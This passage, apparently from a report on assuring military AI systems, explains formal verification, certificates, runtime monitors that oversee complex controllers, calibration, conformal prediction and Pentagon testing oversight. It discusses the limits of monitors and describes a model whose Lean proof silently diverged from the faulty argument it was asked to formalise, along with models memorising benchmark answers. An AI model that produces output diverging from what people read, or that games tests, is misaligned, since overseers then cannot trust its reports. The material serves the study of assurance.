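Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One set of test problems uses image classifiers that its proposer trained this way with the best available methods. One of them correctly labels 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For 66.0% of the images, the label is correct and provably stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a version trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of the images correctly, but without any proof of stability. Even on the specially trained networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 proofs within 1,000 seconds each.

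The size of the changes matters as much as the size of the network. One group of problems concerns indoor images from a camera that moves slightly, and the tools have to cover movements of about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 0.01 millimetres in less than a millionth of a second, so a proof of this kind would not cover the movement between two successive frames of its video.

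Proofs are more informative when the inputs have a clear meaning. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. For example, the tools try to prove that a network's estimate always moves in the right direction when a sensor reading changes, or that it stays within an expected range under given conditions. A maintenance officer would care more about such a property than about a stable label, because an engineer who knows the part can explain why the property should hold. Even when the property is proved, the estimate for a particular bearing may be wrong.

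Verification tools are programs and may contain errors. A user can easily confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but cannot check in the same way a verdict that no counterexample exists. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers, some with counterexamples hidden where the usual search methods miss them. This precaution has become more important because an AI system, Claude Code, wrote most of the second-placed tool over two months. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an output very close to zero may be positive on one machine and negative on another. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for such cases in 2026 but acknowledge that no rule settles them independently of the software that runs the network.

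### Answers that come with a certificate

A proof about a network covers many inputs. Someone who needs only one correct answer can often get a stronger guarantee with less work if the answer comes with evidence that a simple program can check. Computer scientists call an algorithm "certifying" if it produces such evidence with every answer.

For example, a supply convoy has to drive from A to D. The roads are A–B (4 km), A–C (2 km), C–B (1 km), B–D (5 km) and C–D (8 km), all one-way. A program outputs A–C–B–D, which is 8 km long, as a shortest route. Its certificate assigns a number to each place: A = 0, C = 2, B = 3, D = 8. The checker confirms that the number at the end of each road is no greater than the number at its start plus the road's length. For the road from A to B, 3 is no greater than 0 + 4, and the other four roads also pass. This means that no road raises the number by more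 than its length in kilometres. Any route from A to D has to raise the number from 0 to 8, so it must be at least 8 km long, and the proposed route is therefore a shortest one.

The checker does not have to search for routes, and the numbers can come from any source, even a language model's guesses. If the guesses were bad, either some road would fail the test or the number at D would not match the length of the route, and the staff would reject the answer. As long as the question and the map are right, a reliable checker prevents a heuristic AI system's wrong answers from being accepted, though the system may still fail to produce an answer that passes.

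### Mathematics as the favourable case

Mathematics suits this approach better than almost any other field, because a complete proof contains everything needed to check it. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language, and a computer then checks that each step follows from fixed rules. Lean's keyword "sorry" lets an author leave out a step, so users have to check that the finished proof doesn't contain it and adds no assumptions of its own.

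On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, under the title "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

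Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised fourteen more, including repairs to proofs and corrections to claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Checking a proof in Lean catches this kind of error, which a tired reader can miss. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the machine-checked manuscripts first.

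A result can have a valid certificate and still not be useful. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found only seven relevant. One of those seven had a Lean proof. An AI system could similarly give a military staff hundreds of flawless plans that address no real problem.

A less obvious problem is that the certificate can differ from the text that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument for the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression equals 1 but this product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, which Lean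 accepted. A user who relied on Lean's acceptance would have concluded that the faulty argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's best-known result, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. At one point, the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest statement in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments. The researchers do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. So mathematicians can rely on the theorem, but they still have to check the written argument themselves.

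A planning system could create the same gap. Suppose it produces a formal flight plan, a checker approves the plan, and a language model writes a one-page briefing about it. The plan has the aircraft land with 1.5 tonnes of fuel in reserve, but the briefing lists 2.5 tonnes, and a commander who relies on the briefing adds a detour. The certificate covers only the plan. It would be safer to have a simple program copy the numbers from the plan into the briefing.

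Checking an output without a certificate can take even experts longer than a commander can wait. OpenAI also claims that its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, and that they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

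### Which military outputs allow the same

Many schedules allow certificates, as routes do in the convoy example. The fuel check for transport aircraft in the previous section only established that a schedule is workable, but a certificate can sometimes also show that it is the best possible. Suppose five airfields need 230 tonnes of supplies in total and an aircraft carries at most 20 tonnes per flight. Since 230 / 20 = 11.5, every schedule needs at least 12 flights. If the AI system's plan has 12, the staff knows that no plan can use fewer. If it has 14, they know that it uses at most two flights more than necessary, which may be good enough.

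Airspace deconfliction means planning flights so that aircraft, drones and artillery shells stay out of each other's way. Suppose a helicopter flies east at 100 metres per second. At the start, a drone at the same height is 6,000 metres east and 4,000 metres south of it and flies north at 50 metres per second. After t seconds, their distance in metres is

√((6000 − 100t)² + (4000 − 50t)²).

The distance between the two flights is smallest at t = 64, at about 894 metres. If the rule requires at least 500 metres, the plan passes. But if each flight can be up to 200 metres from its planned position, they could come as close as 494 metres, and the plan fails. A program can run this check for every pair of flights in a plan and attach the time and distance of each closest approach, so that any officer can recompute them. The check covers only flights in the plan, which excludes enemy drones.

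Engineers can also examine the scheduling method instead of the individual schedules. In *A Performance Verification Methodology for Resource Allocation Heuristics*, Goel, Mikek and colleagues (2023) do this for rules that computers use to share out work. They describe the rule and its surroundings mathematically, then use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying given conditions, to find the workload that makes the rule perform worst. If the solver finds no bad case, the rule is safe under the stated assumptions. They applied the method to the part of the Linux operating system that spreads tasks over processors and found a case in which an overloaded processor hands tasks to another and then takes them back. The first processor stays overloaded, and its tasks get less than 60% of the running time of any other task.

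An AI system that reassigns aircraft after an airfield closes could fall into a similar loop and keep sending the same planes back and forth. However, the method of Goel and colleagues handles only small versions of a problem and rules that make no random choices. It also checks a mathematical description of the rule, which may differ from the actual program. A large neural network that proposes schedules falls outside these limits, so staff are better off checking each schedule.

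Claims about identity can't be verified this way because they lack a specification. A system can attach the video frame, an intercepted call and an informant's report to the label "combatant", which helps an analyst a great deal. But no simple procedure can use this evidence to confirm definitively that the label is correct.

### Simple monitors over complex controllers

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and intervenes if it gets too close to a limit. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the basic arrangement in 2001. A complex controller normally runs the system, and engineers do not need to prove anything about it. They verify a much simpler backup controller that runs alongside it, and a monitor switches between the two. The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still recover the system, so most of the engineering effort goes into determining when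 to switch.

Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began installing in F-16 fighters in 2014, is a well-tested example of a runtime monitor. It prevents crashes into the ground by continuously comparing the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. A simplified calculation shows when it must act. An aircraft that descends at 100 metres per second and then accelerates upward at 40 metres per second squared loses 100² / (2 × 40) = 125 metres before it stops sinking. A half-second delay adds 50 metres, and a safety margin adds another 50, for a total of 225 metres. Above that height, the monitor does not need to intervene.

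The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive. Auto GCAS uses only position, speed and terrain, so its calculation would be the same if a neural network were flying. Runtime monitors are attractive because their guarantees stay valid when engineers replace the AI system, and do not depend on how often the AI system is wrong.

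DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on applying the idea to neural networks. In its Assured Autonomy programme, Darren Cofer and colleagues demonstrated an aircraft that taxis using a network that processes camera images. They reported in 2020 that several different monitors around the network kept the aircraft safe even when the network had defects. VNN-COMP includes a similar taxiing controller, and the tools try to prove that its steering stays close to a simpler formula. But the proof covers only the runway images that a second network can generate from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. A monitor that detects the aircraft leaving the centre line also works when the runway looks different from any of those images.

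A monitor can only enforce limits on things it can measure. Auto GCAS would be useless with a wrong map or a failed navigation system, and it cannot detect that the pilot is attacking the wrong building. If a monitor relied on the same image-recognition network as the controller, one error could cause both to fail.

A runtime monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. A taxiing aircraft can brake, and a planning system can withhold a strike proposal whose aim point is too close to a hospital. But for an air-defence battery under missile attack, holding fire may be as deadly as firing at the wrong target. If an uncertain radar track could be either an airliner or an incoming missile, no simple fallback is safe in both cases. Someone has to decide which error is worse, and the monitor then enforces that decision.

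### Proofs about the world

Some researchers want proofs to cover the consequences of an AI system's actions, not only fixed limits. DARPA's 2024 programme Artificial Intelligence Quantified seeks mathematical guarantees of what AI systems can do and when they will fail. These are closer to guarantees about performance across many cases than to proofs about single answers. *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (2023) reports that an earlier DARPA programme on explainable AI concluded that many systems trained by trial and error were brittle and impossible to verify.

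In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Seshia, published the most ambitious proposal, "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Supporters hope that AI systems will take over much of the work. The recent results in mathematics give them some support, since finding long formal proofs used to be a major bottleneck.

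*Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* gives a small-scale example of such a proof. The researchers trained a program to command six marines, a medical aircraft and a tank against 16 attacking creatures in the video game *StarCraft 2*. The tank's shells also harm friendly units near the target, so the program rates each possible shot for effectiveness and safety. It uses a small set of readable rules, whose settings are adjusted in training, rather than a large neural network. The researchers checked the program against four specifications, corrected it using the counterexamples they found, and then proved that the corrected version met all four. They suggest that rules of engagement could also serve as specifications.

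The game, however, gives the program the facts that are hardest to get in war. It reports the position and health of every unit and always identifies marines and creatures correctly. A proof that the tank does not fire too close to its own side is reliable only if this information is correct. Critics raise the same objection to the larger proposal. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world completely and precisely enough for the proof's certainty to extend to it. For example, if the world model for a strike records a house as empty because no one has seen anybody enter, the proof that no civilian will die can be free of errors even though a family is inside.

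Supporters can answer that a model need not be exact if it is cautious. Goel and colleagues take this approach, describing the surroundings as loosely as possible so that the model allows everything that can happen in reality and much that cannot. A property that holds in the model then also holds in reality. But they warn that the results can be too pessimistic to be useful, and that engineers then have to add assumptions until the proof succeeds. In the case of the house, a cautious model would allow for people inside any building that nobody has searched. No strike on such a building could then pass the check unless the staff assumed that the building was empty, which is what they wanted to verify.

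The cautious approach works much better in airspace planning. If each aircraft may be 200 metres off its course, planners can route them 400 metres further apart with little disruption to the flights. This works because physical limits keep uncertainty about an aircraft's position small, whereas no such limits apply to uncertainty about who is in a building.

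## Statistical testing and confidence estimates

When nobody can prove that a system's answers are right, developers rely on testing. A test gives an error rate for a population of cases, so an officer looking at a single label knows only how likely it is to be wrong. Other methods attach an uncertainty estimate to each output. These estimates can help an officer decide which outputs to check more closely, but any guarantees they offer also hold only for groups of outputs.

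### What a clean test shows

A detector that makes no mistakes in 300 trials may still have an error rate above zero. If it errs with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 0.5% this is 22%, so a clean run would be no great surprise. For p = 1% it is 4.9%. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, and the error rate at which a clean run has exactly that chance is called the 95% upper bound. For n trials, it is the solution of

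(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate at about 3/n. A clean run of 300 trials therefore supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and it takes about 3,000 clean trials to support 0.1%. A single mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. If engineers then correct that mistake and rerun the same 300 cases, a clean result does not bring the bound back to 1%, because they adjusted the system until it passed those cases. To support the 1% claim again, they need a clean run on 300 new cases.

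Selective reporting also makes the rule unreliable. Suppose a contractor trains 20 versions of a detector, each with a true error rate of 1%, and tests each on 300 fresh cases. Each version has a 4.9% chance of making no errors, so the chance that at least one makes none is 1 − 0.951²⁰, or 63%. A buyer who sees only that version's result will think it is better than the other 19, although all 20 are equally good.

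### Why wartime cases break the assumptions

The rule of three requires independent trials that represent the cases the system will handle in use. Frames of drone footage are often not independent. If 300 test frames come from 10 sightings of trucks, and the detector gets either all or none of the frames in a sighting right, the test has only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is 26% rather than 1%.

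Representativeness is harder to judge, because it depends on a war that may not have started at the time of the test. The detector in the earlier example is right on 99% of images of open ground, 59% of images of vehicles under trees and 95% overall. An enemy who learns about the drones may move half of its vehicles under trees. The detector's overall accuracy then falls to 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 59% = 79%, even though the detector and its accuracy on each type of image have not changed.

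Testing a targeting algorithm in one theatre does not establish its error rate in another. ARI, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, is right about this, but it also argues that an algorithm moved to a new theatre will produce outputs that are confident and wrong. That is too strong as a general rule, since Kang and colleagues found that neural networks often make more cautious predictions on strange inputs.

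Retesting the detector in the new theatre requires labelled cases from there, and the available ones are rarely a representative sample. After a strike, someone may inspect the wreck and find out whether it was a military truck. Nobody inspects most of the vehicles that the detector ignored, so its false positives are more likely to be discovered than its false negatives. The labelled cases are also the ones that are easy to reach, such as vehicles in territory that friendly troops have since taken. An error rate computed from them may be too low or too high for vehicles further behind the front, and analysts cannot tell which from the figures alone.

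A test of 3,000 cases applies to the software version tested, and each new version needs at least a partial repeat. If a supplier updates its model every month, the testers have a month to collect, label and run the cases before their result is out of date.

### Errors in the test itself

All of this assumes that the test marks correct answers as correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, often rejected correct answers. The test contains 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, the AI system receives the program's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a correction. It passes only if the corrected code passes all of the hidden test programs.

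Few benchmarks had been prepared more carefully. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers for each problem, and kept 500. For the 2026 audit, it chose the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required particular details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working program that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not require. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

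OpenAI selected problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% share of flawed problems is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That share comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500 if the rest are sound. A flawless programmer who could not guess the hidden requirements might therefore have scored no more than about 84%, and the best systems had already reached 80.9%.

Besides marking some correct work as wrong, the benchmark gave some models credit for remembering the answers. OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce parts of the problems or their official solutions from memory, because the projects are public and had ended up in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered nearly impossible to solve from the description. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. According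 to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company later found serious defects in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

Military test sets can have the same faults. If analysts labelled 3% of the test images wrongly, a perfect detector would appear to have a 3% error rate, while one that had learned the analysts' mistakes would appear perfect. Secrecy makes such faults harder to find because outside engineers cannot check classified test images as OpenAI's reviewers checked public code. It also offers some protection against memorised answers, if the supplier does not have the images either. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that the White House budget office, in its guidance, tells US agencies to test AI products with data that the vendor cannot access.

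### When real targets are rare

Even a correct test with thousands of representative images can mislead an officer about a single alarm. For example, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 95% of real targets and leaves 95% of other objects unflagged. It might scan 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets.

| | Real targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
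| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are correct, which is 16%. The detector makes mistakes on just 5% of the other objects, but there are 99 times as many of them as there are targets. Written as a formula, the probability of a target given an alarm is

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16.

The base rate, which is the share of real targets among all objects, matters as much here as the quality of the detector. If half of the objects were targets, 95% of the alarms would be correct. That share would fall to 68% if 1 in 10 objects were targets, and to less than 2% if 1 in 1,000 were. Developers often test on sets with many targets because they need enough examples, and they may then accurately advertise that 95% of alarms were correct. The same detector will mostly raise false alarms over a city, where nearly every vehicle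 is civilian.

Overall accuracy does not show this. The detector in the table classifies 95% of all objects correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99% correctly without finding anything.

The detector may still be very useful. Analysts who check its 590 alarms instead of all 10,000 objects save 94% of the work and miss 5 of the 100 targets. The danger is that someone treats an alarm as an identification. A second sensor with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms from 16% to about 78%, if its errors were independent of the first sensor's. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would help even more, because false alarms would fall from 495 to about 10 and 91% of all alarms would be correct. But by the rule of three, developers would need to test about 3,000 non-targets without a single alarm to support a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and those non-targets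 would have to resemble the objects over that city.

### Calibrated scores

An officer can read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the alarm is correct only if the scores are calibrated, which means that 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Testers check this by grouping answers with similar scores and counting how many are right. If a truck detector scores 200 detections at about 0.9 and only 150 are trucks, it is overconfident at that level, because the score should have been 0.75.

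Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that many modern image classifiers were overconfident in this way, and that a simple correction often removed most of the problem. A network with two classes computes a raw score for each, and the gap z between them determines the probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

T is normally 1, and with z = 2.2 the network then reports 90%. With T = 2, the same gap gives 75%, which is the correct figure for the 200 detections. Engineers can find a suitable T by trying different values on labelled examples until the reported probabilities match the observed success rates, a procedure called temperature scaling. It changes all scores together without changing their order, so the officer gets more accurate percentages but the detector is no better at telling trucks from tractors.

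Calibration alone also guarantees little. In the example with 1 real target in 100 objects, a program that gives every object a 1% chance of being a target is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the target. If a detector with calibrated scores gives each of 100 objects a 90% chance of being a target, roughly ten of them will not be targets, and someone who sees only the scores can't tell which ones.

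The base rate affects calibration as well. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on test images of which half show targets, and it gives an object a score of 95%. The evidence in the image then favours "target" by 19 to 1. In a place where only 1 object in 100 is a target, the odds before looking are 1 to 99, so the odds after looking are 19 to 99, and the correct probability is about 16%. Staff who know the new base rate can make this correction with simple arithmetic, but in war they often have to guess the rate.

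In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared several methods for estimating uncertainty under distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. They altered test images step by step, for example by adding noise or blur. As the alterations became stronger, accuracy fell and the reported probabilities generally became less reliable. Methods that were well calibrated on ordinary images were not always well calibrated on altered ones. Temperature scaling, which sets T using labelled examples available before the shift, was among the methods that deteriorated badly.

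### Several networks instead of one

Ensembles held up best overall in that comparison. To build an ensemble, engineers train several networks, often five or ten, from different random starting points and average their answers. Suppose five networks give probabilities for "truck" between 0.92 and 0.96 for a vehicle in the open, but 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15 for a shape under a camouflage net. A single network might have returned 0.95 for the second image, but the ensemble's average is 0.56, and the wide spread indicates that the answer depends on chance differences in training.

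However, networks that learned from the same images can all be wrong in the same way. If every army truck in the training data was green and the farmer's truck is green too, all five networks may agree on 0.95. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of a correct answer than disagreement is of a possible error. Stadelmann and colleagues add that such methods often need a lot of computing power and specialist knowledge, and that many commercial systems do not include them.

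### Confidence in language models

Language models raise a further difficulty because they assign probabilities to words, not to the truth of claims. A model may give a low probability to "the convoy left at dawn" because "the convoy set off at first light" would have served just as well. Multiple-choice questions avoid this, since each answer is a single letter. On such questions, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's probabilities were very well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which it learned to predict text. They were clearly less well calibrated after the later stages that made it a helpful assistant, which is the version a commander would use.

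One can also ask the model how sure it is. Xiong, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) and found that the models' stated confidence was usually too high, clustering between 80% and 100%. More capable models did better, though still not well. The models in these two studies are now old, so the exact figures no longer matter. But a staff that buys a new model should measure its calibration rather than assume it has improved.

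Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) groups the answers by meaning and uses the spread across groups as a sign of uncertainty. If a model is asked ten times where a brigade has its headquarters and names six different towns, it is probably making them up. If it names the same wrong town every time, perhaps because an outdated report appears often in its sources, this method will not detect the error. Farquhar and colleagues present it as a way to catch arbitrary inventions, which are only one kind of mistake.

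### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Vladimir Vovk and others developed it from the 1990s onwards. It works with any model, however badly calibrated, because it uses the model's scores only to rank cases.

The engineers first take n labelled examples that the model has not seen in training. For each one, they compute how badly the model did as s = 1 − (the probability it gave to the correct label). They choose an acceptable failure rate α, sort the n values from smallest to largest, and take the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a threshold q. For a new input x, the system then returns every label y whose value would have been no worse than q:

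C(x) = { y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q }.

For example, with n = 99 and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If that is 0.7, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 30%. An image with the scores "truck" 55%, "tractor" 35% and "bus" 10% then gets the answer "truck or tractor". The guarantee, called coverage, is

P(the true label is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof is mostly counting. Adding the new case, with its true label, to the 99 old ones gives 100 cases. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, the set contains the true label.

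The condition that nothing distinguishes the new case is called exchangeability. It means that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable, which is true if they are independent draws from the same population. It fails when the labelled examples come from last summer and the new image from this winter, or when the enemy has changed its camouflage in between. The ranks are then no longer equally likely, and coverage may be well below 90% even though the sets look the same.

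The guarantee is also an average over cases. If 10% of the images show vehicles under trees, a system with 95% coverage on open ground and 45% under trees still meets a 90% guarantee, because 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The problem is worse when targets are rare. If 1 object in 100 is a target, a system that returns only the label "not a target" for every object has 99% coverage and misses every target. Engineers can set separate thresholds for trees and open ground, or for targets and non-targets, if they have enough labelled examples of each. But no method can promise 90% coverage for each individual input without further assumptions, unless its answers are too broad to be useful, as Barber, Candès and colleagues explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021).

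*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) loosens the exchangeability condition by adjusting the threshold after each answer, making the prediction sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches the chosen level, however the data change. But the method needs prompt feedback on whether each answer was right. A weather service knows by the evening whether it rained, while a targeting staff may wait months for such feedback or never receive it. Without it, the system cannot adjust the threshold.

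A set of labels that accurately reflects the model's uncertainty can still be useful. An analyst who sees "truck or tractor" knows that the image does not settle the question, whereas a box labeled "truck" with a score of 0.55 is easier to misread. When the choice is between "combatant" and "civilian", the set may contain both labels in nearly every difficult case. That would be correct, and the staff would have to find other evidence.

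### Unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

A system can also try to detect inputs that are unlike its training data. A common method records the signals inside the network for each training image and measures how far a new image's signals lie from them. The software adds a warning if the distance exceeds a set limit. It would not add one if an aid agency had taken over a warehouse from fighters and the building looked the same as before.

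The warning threshold also involves a trade-off. Engineers might set it so that only 5% of ordinary inputs trigger a warning. At the 6 million pages a day that US officials attribute to Maven, this would mean 300,000 unnecessary warnings daily. A higher threshold would reduce that number but miss more of the strange inputs. To measure how many it misses, testers need examples of strange inputs, and the ones they think of may differ from those that a war produces. For example, a detector that reliably spots snow may miss a new kind of decoy.

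A system can also abstain when its confidence is too low, passing the case to a person instead of answering. For example, a system might make 50 errors on 1,000 images. If it declines the 200 images with the lowest confidence and 35 of the errors are among them, 15 errors remain in 800 answers, and the error rate falls from 5% to 1.9%. At five minutes per image, an analyst would need almost 17 hours to review the declined images. Abstention lowers the error rate only if errors tend to have lower confidence than correct answers. If the errors were spread evenly, declining 200 images would remove 10 of them, and the error rate among the other 800 would still be 5%.

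Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual benchmarks discourage language models from declining to answer. Most award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. They propose subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in advance. With one point for a correct answer and minus nine for a wrong one, answering at confidence p is worth p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 90%. A military buyer could set the penalty according to the harm a wrong answer would do. How well this works depends on the model's calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches its accuracy.

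### How the Pentagon tests AI

The Pentagon's guidance on testing AI distinguishes tests of the model alone, of the model inside a larger system, of people working with the system, and of the whole under realistic operating conditions. The last kind comes closest to wartime use. It can reveal, for example, that a detector works well on stored images but receives new ones too late over a poor radio link.

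The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees such tests. Congress set it up in 1983 as an independent authority after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests, according to a letter from lawmakers published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant work that was slowing weapons delivery, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports.

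The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up as follows:

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Of these, air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Of these, land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Of these, cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

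The number of weapon programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that troops were now more likely to get weapons with undocumented faults. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months after work on a support contract stopped. These findings rest partly on the views of people whose office had lost most of its posts, but the figures in the table are consistent with them, even after the partial recovery by January 2026.

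Many new systems never come under DOT&E oversight. The Pentagon has a faster procurement route for prototypes and rapid fielding, and of roughly 110 programmes on it, 15 were on the oversight list in February 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter. The lawmakers also complain that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. Some tests would be hard to run even with full staff. DOT&E acknowledges gaps in the means to test long-range attacks in which networks link many sensors and weapons, where a wrong label can spread furthest.

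A separate office promotes AI across the department and oversees its responsible use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports that the department counted 378 uses of AI in February. Testing each one well enough to support an error rate of 0.1% would take more than 1.1 million cases in total, all with known correct answers, and the tests would have to be repeated after every major update. Many uses probably do not need such a low rate, but someone has to decide which ones do. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division for responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts and that 29 of the 64 measures in the department's plan were incomplete.

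GAO also questioned officials from ten AI projects, some of them at an early stage. Officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to estimate how common this is among all 378, but each case matters because monitoring is the only way to notice that a test result no longer applies. Six of the ten had identified risks in operating their systems, which may be a good sign, since a team that has tested nothing will not have found any.

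The AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "AI". Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now lists only two officials, and that Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who directs the Maven programme. The new name does not change any testing rules, but it has become harder for outsiders to find out who is responsible for the results.

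### British practice and what a test report should contain

Britain gives more weight to documented arguments. JSP 936, a 2024 policy, requires each part of the Ministry of Defence to submit statements about its AI systems with evidence that auditors can check. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes assurance as gathering evidence and arranging it into a logical argument, so that decision-makers know how much confidence a system deserves. The evidence can include test results, proofs about components and experience in use. However, the senior officers who sign the statements do not test or certify systems themselves, and the ministry describes its implementation as still "at a formative stage".

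Even a complete statement of this kind can fail to help an officer judge a single alarm. ARI wants the US Congress to require a standard "model card" before any contract award, listing the tests, the training data and the known ways the system fails. For the detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the card would also have to give the share of real targets in the test set. Without that figure, an officer cannot tell whether "95% of alarms were correct" will still be true over a city where 1 vehicle in 100 is a target.

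## Checks by other AI systems and tracing to sources

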